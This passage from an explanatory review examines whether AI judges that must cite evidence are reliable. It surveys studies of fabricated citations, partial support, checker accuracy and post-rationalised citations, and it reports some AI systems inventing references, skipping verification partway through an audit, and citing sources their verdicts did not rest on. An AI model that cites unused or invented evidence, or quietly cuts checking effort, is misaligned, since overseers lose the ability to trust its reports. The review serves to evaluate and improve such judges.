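The best recent figures come from systems that answer questions rather than from AI judges. Zhang and colleagues wrote 222 medical questions with the help of a language model and gave fourteen models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation from a named section. A program checked that each quotation existed, and a language model then decided whether the quotations supported the claim. That model saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, which is what a busy doctor would see without opening the guideline.

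The table shows eight of the fourteen models. The last two columns cover only claims with at least one genuine quotation.

| Model | Quotations that failed the text search | Claims with less than full support | Claims with no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9% | 21.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.3% |
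| Kimi K3 | 0.9% | 66.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.0% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 21.2% | 61.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.8% | 63.8% | 12.6% |

Eleven of the fourteen models failed the text search on 5.5% or less of their quotations. The other three, all small or older models, failed on 21% to 34%. Invented quotations are now a minor problem for strong judges that are given the source, and a text search can catch most of those that still occur.

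A model that has to cite from memory does much worse. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about science, medicine and US law to twelve openly available models without giving them sources. Nine of the models had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. When these nine were asked a plain question, 39.5% of their answers contained an invented reference, compared with 68.9% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. Models have more chances to invent a reference when they cite more or write more. To test the effect of length, Naboulsi also asked for answers of similar length without mentioning sources, and 47.1% of those contained an invented reference.

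The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, and all are well behind the current best, so the percentages probably don't apply to a leading model. The comparison between prompts is more informative. Telling a model to cite sources can lead it to invent them when it has no text to quote, which matters for judges that check factual claims from memory.

### How often genuine quotations fall short

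A far more common failure, even in strong models, was a genuine quotation that did not fully support the claim. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the text search, but 62% of the claims it gave quotations for went beyond the quoted text. In one answer, the model advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.

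In most of the shortfalls, the quotation supported part of the claim but left out a detail, so a reader who wants to verify every detail can't do so from the quotations alone. For the eleven models that quoted reliably, under 2% of quotations had no bearing on their claim.

The answering models usually had grounds for what they wrote but quoted too little of the text. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the sections that each answering model had read for passages covering the unsupported details. Adding these passages raised the share of claims with full support from 37% to 85% for Claude Opus 5 and from 76% to 93% for GPT-5.4. The higher figures are less certain because the researchers' published human check covers the support judgments but not this search.

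These results don't transfer directly to judges. The models had to write medical prose, and some packed several details into one sentence. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims that were shorter than 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. A judge that rules on one narrow criterion makes a shorter claim, so its quotations should fall short less often. But the researchers wrote every question from a passage in the guidelines, so there was always something to quote. A judge often has to decide about things that a transcript doesn't contain.

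Most of the models improved when the researchers told them to quote support for every point in a sentence, though a gap remained. This suggests explicitly asking an AI judge to support its whole verdict, because a judge told only to "quote the evidence" can comply by quoting one relevant line.

### How reliable are the checkers?

For most of these figures, a language model judged what counted as support. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its answers. Its agreement with them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.85). Two other AI models repeated the task on all the answers and agreed less closely with DeepSeek (0.79 and 0.65).

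AI checkers do much worse when a claim only slightly overstates its source. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, which justifies one claim but not the other, because the other is slightly stronger. For example, one passage gives Ebola's reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) as around 1.5 to 2.0. That justifies a claim about the range but not the claim that the number is 2.0.

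A good checker should give a claim that the passage justifies a higher score than one that overstates it. The researchers asked four AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the passage supported each claim. The models failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of trials. Failures fell to 24.5% when the instructions told the models to consider whether the passage warranted such strong wording. Listing the kinds of overstatement to look for did not change the failure rate further.

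The researchers behind the 47.2% figure picked passages where small differences in wording matter, and they counted every tie as a failure, even if the model had rejected both claims. The figure therefore doesn't show how often AI checkers accept overstatements in ordinary work. It is also consistent with the high agreement that Zhang and colleagues measured, because a checker can judge exaggerations badly and still agree with people most of the time. In their data, only 54 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls exaggerated the strength, scope or causal meaning of the source, and the other 347 were added details.

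But a difference this small may decide an AI judge's verdict. In the refund log, for example, the verdict depends on the difference between "a limit applies" and "the limit is $50."

Checkers can also be too strict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, examined 150 errors that five AI verifiers made on claims known to be correct. In 91.3% of cases, the verifier had applied a stricter standard than the definition of support, or the search system had failed to supply the right passage. Few errors came from faulty reasoning about evidence the verifier had seen.

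Reference labels are sometimes wrong. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that checks which page of a long document supports a claim. Its developers re-examined all 608 labels that differed from the system's output. In 72.9% of these cases the citation supported the claim, so the label was wrong. In another 17.6% it supported part of the claim, and the annotators disagreed about the rest.

A single score can also hide which kind of mistake a checker makes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports that judges with similar F1 scores had substantially different rates of false positives and false negatives. Suppose two checkers each assess 50 good citations and 50 bad ones:

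| | Good citations accepted | Bad citations accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Checker B | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.80 |

Checkers A and B have the same F1, but B accepts half of the bad citations while A accepts a fifth. If developers used B to provide rewards in training, it would reward bad citations much more often than A would.

### What counts as an error

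Rankings also depend on what counts as an error. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of automated citation checking, treats a claim that goes further than a partly supportive source as a minor error. Wang and colleagues built their whole test around such claims. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash if partial support is enough (99.7% of quoted claims against 99.3%), but much lower if only full support counts (37.8% against 66.9%).

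*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same problem among tools that check references. Its benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some faulty in one of fourteen ways. It tests whether the details of a reference are right, not whether the cited work supports a claim. Some entries describe a real paper but get a detail wrong, such as the conference. Which tool ranked first depended on whether such entries were counted as fabricated citations.

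Kim and colleagues also show how false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the faulty entries, but it also flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. If 20 of every 1,000 references in submitted papers were faulty, the model would flag about 18 of them at these rates, along with about 151 valid references, so only about one flag in nine would be right. Letting another model, GPT-5.1, look up each entry in databases raised the share of faulty entries it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false alarms from 41% of valid entries to 48%.

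There is no difficulty in confirming that a source exists when an AI judge quotes from a text in its prompt, but a second model that checks whether the quotes support the judge's claims may still raise false alarms. If nearly all of the judge's citations are sound, even a fairly accurate checker may flag more sound citations than faulty ones.

### Accurate quotations from replaced documents

A citation can pass both checks and still mislead if a newer document has replaced its source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice this. It used internet standards, for which an official index records which document replaced which. The judges saw an answer that cited an old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some versions of the test, they also saw a line from a record of replacements.

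With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 old standards as still in force. The judges did much better on those 24 without the record.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
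| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges could usually tell from the texts that the standard was out of date, but most accepted the citation when an official-looking line contradicted this. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors it had missed because of that line. The warning also brought back false alarms about old standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

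The test covers one kind of document and one kind of error, but it suggests a risk in giving an AI judge the result of an earlier check. A note that "the program has verified this quotation" might make the judge less likely to examine whether the quotation supports the claim, although Shah and colleagues didn't test that.

### A judge that changed during an audit

Naboulsi's study of invented references checked citations in two stages. The twelve models produced 40,840 citations. A program looked them up in five databases of research papers and court cases and confirmed 8,860 as real. An AI judge with web search then labelled each of the other 31,980 as real, fabricated or unverifiable. The judge could also have reported that a real work didn't support the claim, but it never did, so in effect the audit tested whether the cited works existed.

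In an early trial, the combined system of databases and judge matched human labels on 96% of 50 citations, compared with 88% for always answering "real". Naboulsi later labelled 150 citations from the main study, deliberately including more fabricated ones. On this harder sample, weighted to reflect the full set of citations, the system was 72% accurate, compared with 55% for always answering "real".

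Naboulsi noticed in the judge's records that the judge began checking citations less partway through the run. The records include the judge's own report of how much effort it put into verifying each citation, and Naboulsi used these reports to divide the run into three periods.

| | First 16,500 citations | Next 7,500 | Last 7,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations judged without any checking | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
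| Verdict "real" | 46.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| Verdict "fabricated" | 36.9% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Verdict "unverifiable" | 16.7% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of citations was almost the same in all three periods, so the change probably came from the judge or its search tools. Skipped checks don't explain the change, because even among citations the judge did check, the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 52% between the first and second periods. In the last period, the judge returned to its earlier level of checking but still called about half of the citations fabricated.

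It is less clear whether the judge became less accurate. Measured against Naboulsi's human labels, it was right on 85.9% of 71 citations from the first period and 73.3% of 30 from the second. With so few cases, the true difference could lie anywhere from a 5-point improvement to a 30-point decline (p = 0.13). Naboulsi was the only person to label the citations, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

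Naboulsi then had the judge reassess 500 of the same citations, half from each of the first two periods, using identical prompts. By then the judge had resumed its normal level of checking. If it had wrongly called many real works fabricated in the second period, some of those verdicts should have changed to "real", but only 3 of 112 did. Most changes involved citations that the judge had first called unverifiable. In the first-period sample, it now called 29 of these fabricated.

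The judge therefore seems to have become less likely to leave a case undecided, while still distinguishing real from fabricated works much as before. This evidence is limited because the reassessment used the judge after it had changed, so a lasting bias towards "fabricated" would also have affected the second set of verdicts.

The records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi had to reconstruct the timing from the order of the entries. Repeating the same small batch of citations with known answers every few thousand items would have shown directly whether the judge's accuracy had changed and in which direction.

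## Does the verdict depend on the evidence cited?

A quotation can be genuine and support the verdict without having influenced it. The judge may reach its verdict for other reasons and then find a passage that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The answer and citation would look the same whether the model took the answer from the document or knew it from training and picked a document that agreed.

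A verdict can be right even if the judge didn't base it on the evidence it cited. The "not met" verdict on the refund log was correct, though the judge may have based it on the customer's complaint instead of the lines it cited. A reader can use those lines to confirm the verdict, but not to predict how the judge will handle the next log.

### Three ways to test reliance

Suppose we swap lines 4 and 5 of the refund log, so that the agent gives the amount and then pays. The judge correctly returns "met" and quotes both lines. To find out whether it relied on them, we can run it again on three edited logs:

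1. Remove the quoted lines. Nothing now shows the agent giving the amount, so the judge should no longer answer "met".
2. Keep only the quoted lines. They prove that the agent met the criterion, so the judge should still answer "met".
3. Alter a quoted line to mean the opposite, such as "The agent refuses to tell the customer what the refund limit is." The judge should now answer "not met".

Altering the line can reveal a flaw in a judge that passes the removal test. The judge might answer "met" whenever a line mentions the amount, regardless of the line's content.

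Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so each test needs a control in which the judge sees the original text again. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used this control with a model that forecasts events from news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all. Larger changes in the forecast were only weakly associated with larger changes in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

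### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the first two tests into formulas. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its original verdict on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the cited spans. Then $x \setminus r$ is the text without those spans, and

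$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose two judges return "met" on the swapped log and quote the same two lines.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "met", full log | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the quoted lines | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| With only the quoted lines | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.05 | 0.50 |

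Judge A's high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores show that it relied on the cited lines (for sufficiency, lower is better). Judge B hardly needed them. A reader who saw only the verdicts and quotations could not tell the two judges apart.

Evidence that looks right to people may have little effect on a model. On one of the ERASER datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of finding the words behind a model's answer. The words with the highest attention weights (numbers inside the model that control how it combines words) matched people's choices slightly better than the words found by LIME, a method that involves varying the input and measuring how the output changes. But removing the high-attention words lowered the model's confidence by only 0.036 on average, compared with 0.029 for random words and 0.213 for LIME's words.

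Developers can also inflate these scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised one method's comprehensiveness on yes/no questions from 0.05 to 0.59 while the model's F1 stayed at 58.4%. And the formulas use the probability of the verdict word, which is no longer meaningful once a judge has written out its reasoning. Recent studies therefore tend to count how many verdicts change.

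### Removing the evidence round by round

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the removal test to judges that check factual claims. The judge receives a claim and a document divided into sentences. It answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cites the sentences it used. A program deletes those sentences and asks again, then deletes whatever the judge cites next, for four rounds in all.

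The researchers used only claims that the full document supports or refutes. A judge that relies on its evidence should abstain once that evidence is gone. Its accuracy, still measured against the original labels, should then drop to zero, so in this test a steep fall is a good result. If $a_0$ is the accuracy at the start and $a_r$ the accuracy after $r$ rounds, the three measures are

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0} \qquad \text{end-state retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}$$

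$$\text{ideal offset} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

Higher scores are better on all three measures, although the names of the last two suggest the opposite. If a judge's accuracy starts at 80% and falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, its immediate sensitivity is 50%, its end-state retention is 87.5% and its ideal offset is 80%. The ideal offset doesn't adjust for starting accuracy, so a judge that was often wrong to begin with gets a misleadingly high score.

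These are the results on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia:

| Judge | Starting accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9% | 60.0% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% | 62.8% |
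| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with deletions | 95.2% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Without extra training, Llama kept 56% of its starting accuracy after a program deleted the sentences it had cited, and 32% after four rounds of deletion. In one case, a Llama model judged that a document supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the program deleted the supporting sentence, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

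Ordinary fine-tuning on claims, their evidence and the correct labels raised Llama's accuracy to 96.2%. But the fine-tuned judge kept 89% of that accuracy without the evidence. A judge can therefore be highly accurate and cite its sources while hardly depending on them.

Deng and colleagues also trained models on each document twice, once complete and once without the evidence, in which case the correct response was to abstain. This raised immediate sensitivity to 99% on FEVER and to 87–96% on three other datasets, about science, climate and COVID-19, where ordinary fine-tuning gave 4–10%.

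The near-perfect scores come from a test that closely resembles the training. They show that the models learned to abstain when the evidence is missing, but not that their verdicts depend on the content of the evidence. A model could pass every round by abstaining when it finds no relevant sentence and otherwise answering from memory. Altering the sentences would reveal this, but the researchers only deleted them.

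### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained words from the model's answer. They used Command R+, a model trained to answer questions with citations, and gave it five Wikipedia passages per question. They took a short phrase from its answer, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. A model that cites the passage it used should not switch its citation to the altered passage.

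Command R+ cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of trials in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer. They measure how readily the model cites a passage with matching words, so they can't be used to estimate what share of its ordinary citations are to passages the answer didn't depend on.

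Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the passage about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the original passage was still there.

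The planted words led to the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% of claims on a set of web texts. We can't conclude that newer models cite more faithfully than Command R+, because the model, the prompt and the scoring all differed.

When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That rate is misleading, because in the control, without the planted words, the model cited them 100% of the time. Counting only citations for the claim in question gave a more believable rate of 11% to 20%.

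They also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search for information. That training mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original, and one cited slightly less faithfully. Rewarding correct verdicts may likewise do little to make an AI judge cite the evidence it used.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the doctored passage may just be following the instruction to cite the passages, since that passage now contains the words of the claim. Moving a citation this way shows that the model matches words when it picks a source, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

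### Changing what the passage says

Altering a fact in the passages a model reads gives more direct evidence of whether it uses them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages it had read. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the same question again. A model that uses the passages should then report the false number rather than repeat the original from memory.

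Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these remembered answers, about as often as to answers taken from the passages.

How often a model answers from memory depends on how believable the false number is. For Qwen2.5 7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Some of these models may have read the passage and sensibly rejected it. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false number but also gave the real one and said the source seemed wrong.

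Small oversights in the editing can also distort the results. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that answered "2016" might have taken the answer from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automated support checks did no better than chance at spotting answers given from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary texts, where the remembered fact usually matches the passage. But in the altered passages the cited text contradicted the answer, so a good checker should have noticed. The poor result is therefore better explained by the small checking models they used than by an unavoidable limit.

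### Verdicts that outlast their stated reasons

Most of these experiments concern answers to questions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested AI systems on a task closer to a judge's, deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, a language model rewrote the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and another model checked the edit. The system then judged the new record.

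| System | Model | Rejections that changed to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Direct verdict, asked to list the changes needed | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Direct verdict | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

Faulty edits explain part of the shortfall. A clinician reviewed a sample of the edits and found about 80% valid. Even if none of the faulty edits changed a verdict, valid edits would have changed it only about 33% to 81% of the time.

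Some systems may also have left out a reason for rejecting the patient. If a patient is too old and has the wrong diagnosis, but the system mentions only age, it should still reject the patient after the age is corrected. Its answer would be incomplete, but the verdict may well have depended on the reason it gave. Asking the direct-verdict system to list every change the patient would need raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%, which fits this explanation, but much of the gap remained.

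Legal verdicts show a similar gap. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case the same and changed the legal rule the model had to apply. For example, a model might first have to decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated his right to private life, and then whether they violated the ban on torture. Across seven models and four kinds of task, 67% to 100% of answers named the correct rule. But changing the rule changed only 30% to 77% of verdicts in European human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

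An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, because two rules can lead to the same outcome. The models also responded to more than wording. In one set of human rights cases, changing the rule changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, while rephrasing the question changed 14% to 23%. The evidence is weakest for a task in which the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". At most 22% of answers changed, but the models may have been able to answer correctly from the rest of the text, which stayed the same.

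### What else could keep a verdict in place?

The main objection to removal tests is that a verdict may legitimately stay the same because the judge relied on other passages that support it, or on true background knowledge. Partly for this reason, Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages was a weak way to identify answers from memory. Changing a fact everywhere it appears is more informative, because the model then has to choose between the changed version and the one it remembers.

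Passages that a model doesn't cite can strongly affect its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered that two film-makers had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

Repeated deletion partly addresses this problem. On FEVER, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% of its accuracy after the first deletion but less than 2% after the fourth, so many of the verdicts that survived the first deletion were probably based on other sentences. The fine-tuned version of Llama lost almost nothing after the first round, which suggests that it was answering from memory. But the procedure deletes only what the judge cites, so if the judge cites nothing, or a sentence that doesn't exist, any remaining evidence stays in the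 document.

Researchers can rule out background knowledge by using facts that the model can't have learned. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs texts about real people and places with matching texts about invented ones. The difference in a model's performance between the two shows how much its knowledge of the real ones helped. A simpler check is to ask the model for a verdict before showing it the evidence. This shows what the model already believes, but not whether it relies on that belief once it has the evidence.

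An AI judge that reads a private log, such as the refund log, can't base its verdict on prior knowledge of what happened. It can still rely on lines it didn't cite, or on general expectations such as "support agents usually explain the rules". It may also respond to irrelevant cues. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, but their justifications never mentioned the labels.

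A changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge relied on the cited evidence either. Removing a passage can leave a strange or broken text, and the judge may be reacting to that. *MM-SCALE* (2026) raises this concern about its own test, which replaced images with grey patches. Edited evidence may also not clearly call for the new verdict that researchers intended. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), human reviewers found that only 88 of 100 edited pieces of evidence did.

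The most convincing test would therefore use invented or private facts, change every mention of the decisive fact, keep the text natural, and include only cases where the edit changes the correct verdict. It would also rerun the judge on unedited texts to measure how often its verdicts change by chance.

### Why reliance matters for accuracy

Replacing a judge's quotation won't correct its verdict if the verdict doesn't depend on the quotation. Suppose a judge wrongly returns "met" on the original refund log and a program rejects its quotation. The judge can quote line 5 instead and still return "met". *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that some judges rule against evidence they have just listed. Some judges also return verdicts that contradict their own reasoning.

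A failed check may still be a useful warning. Wrong verdicts should be harder to support than right ones, so a judge that can't find a good quotation is more likely to be wrong. A person or another judge can then review the case.

Relying more on the evidence doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Deng and colleagues trained Llama with and without the examples in which they had deleted the evidence, keeping the rest of the training the same. The examples made its verdicts depend far more on the evidence but lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points on three datasets and by 9.9 points on climate claims. However, the tests left out claims for which "not enough information" was the right answer, where learning to abstain should help most.

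The clinical-trial researchers built a system whose decisions have to follow from the recorded evidence. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program determines whether the patient qualifies. With GPT-4.1, the system reached an F1 of 0.900, compared with 0.884 for the best conventional judge. With GPT-5 mini on another dataset, it scored 0.828 against 0.776. The system also handles missing information differently, so greater reliance on the evidence may not explain the gain. People can trace the system's mistakes. Of its 59 disagreements with the labels on the second dataset, 31 came from assumptions about missing information and 10 from misreading the text.

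## Do judges that must cite evidence reach the right verdict more often?

In 2026, two groups of researchers compared a judge's verdicts with and without a citation requirement. Both found that the judge did slightly better when it had to cite, but neither result is statistically clear. Judges improved much more when researchers gave them evidence they hadn't had before.

### Essay scores with and without quotations

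Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested a system called RULERS, which scores a text in three stages:

1. A language model turns the written rubric into a checklist of 20 items. The system then locks the checklist, so that the judge applies identical wording to every text.
2. The judge reads the text as a list of numbered sentences. It rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and quotes evidence for each broader trait, such as organisation or language. A program checks that each quotation occurs in the sentence the judge named.
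3. A statistical model converts the ratings into a final score. Hong and colleagues fit this model to 200 texts that people have already scored, so it can correct a judge that is always harsher or kinder than human markers.

Between the second and third stages, the system adds up the ratings for each trait. If $d_j$ is the rating of item $j$ and the trait has $n$ items, its share of the possible points is

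$$\mu = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}$$

A trait with five items rated 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 earns 6 of 10 points, so $\mu = 0.6$. On a scale from 1 to 6 this becomes $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$.

Some items need more than one sentence as evidence. To rate how an argument develops, the judge cites a paragraph and quotes a supporting sentence from it. To rate tone, it writes a short comment and points to typical passages. If no passage could settle an item, the judge still rates it but reports lower confidence.

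To measure what the evidence contributes, Hong and colleagues removed the quotations and the program's check but kept the checklist and the statistical model. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the judge's agreement with human scores as quadratic weighted kappa. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

| Texts | Size of test set | With evidence | Without evidence | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
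|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 7,421 | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 1,038 | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 1,979 | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| WebNLG (sentences written from structured data) | 611 | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.052 | 0.043 |

A standard error shows how much a figure would typically vary if the researchers drew a different sample of texts. Hong and colleagues publish one for each kappa, and the last column combines them:

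$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{with}}^2 + SE_{\text{without}}^2}$$

A difference is usually considered clear when it is at least about twice its standard error. The gain on WebNLG is 1.2 times its standard error, and the other three are 0.6 to 0.7 times theirs, so none is clear alone. All four differences favour evidence, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the evidence made no difference. The average gain is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.019, so the true average could plausibly be anything from a very small loss (0.008) to a useful gain (0.069).

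These calculations treat the two versions as if they had scored different texts. If they scored the same ones, a paired analysis could be much sharper. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts with each prompt, and the citation requirement raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%. If we treat the verdicts as separate samples, the gain is only 1.6 times its standard error. But suppose we compare them item by item and find that only 60 verdicts changed, 40 from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. Then

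$$z = \frac{40 - 20}{\sqrt{40 + 20}} \approx 2.6$$

The gain is now clear, because the 940 unchanged verdicts no longer add noise. Similarly, the gain on WebNLG would pass the usual threshold if the sampling errors of its two kappas were correlated above about 0.63.

In the ablation on ASAP 2.0, the standard error without evidence (0.041) is oddly high, about seven times the standard error with it (0.006). A test on about 150 essays would give an error that large, so Hong and colleagues may have run the version without evidence on a small subset. If so, a paired analysis could use only the essays that both versions scored.

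The experiment also can't separate the effect of quoting from that of checking the quotations, since it removed both. The instructions ask for the checklist ratings before the quotations. If the judge answers in that order, the quotations can't change the ratings, although they may still affect the confidence signals that go into the statistical model.

Evidence mattered less than the other two parts of RULERS. Removing it lowered performance by 0.030 on average. Letting the judge reinterpret the rubric each time lowered it by 0.045, and skipping the step that matches the spread of its scores to that of human scores lowered it by 0.064. Without evidence, RULERS still reached 0.683 on ASAP 2.0, compared with 0.541 when the same judge simply gave each essay a score and the researchers calibrated those scores in the same way. Most of the system's advantage over a plain prompt therefore does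 not come from requiring evidence.

Hong and colleagues also tested AutoScore, an earlier system that picks out the relevant parts of a text before scoring it. They ran it with four models on the four datasets. In 12 of the 16 combinations, its scores agreed with human scores less than those from a plain prompt asking for a score. AutoScore differs from the plain prompt in other ways too, so extraction may not be the cause of the lower agreement, but it doesn't guarantee better scores.

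### A citation for every complaint

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran a simpler test of the citation requirement. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 166 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked statements that contradicted or went beyond the source passages. In one condition, the judge read the source as ordinary text. In the other, they numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for each error it reported.

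| | No citation required | Citation required |
|---|---|---|
| False complaints per error-free answer | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| Share of real errors found | 92.7% | 92.2% |

Only 33 of the answers were free of errors. The judge made about 111 false complaints about them when it didn't have to cite evidence and about 95 when it did. Both counts are high partly because the researchers pooled the complaints from three attempts at each answer.

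The judge made 14% fewer false reports and found almost the same share of the real errors, as we would expect if the requirement discourages a judge from reporting things that aren't there. But the reduction fell short of the 25% target that Kumar and colleagues set before the run, and they ran this comparison only once, with one judge. The numbering alone could also have helped, by making it easier for the judge to match a statement to a sentence.

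The improvement is also much smaller than the one in people. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, requiring an excerpt cut paid workers' errors by 43%, though that figure counts all wrong answers and the AI judge's counts only false complaints. The difference is still consistent with the idea that the workers may have improved partly because the requirement deterred careless work, which isn't the main problem with an AI judge.

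### Checking the claims behind a verdict

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, went a step further and studied checking what the judge cites. Their system, SAURON, judges AI agents using the execution trace (the log of what the agent did) and the final state (the files and data the agent left behind).

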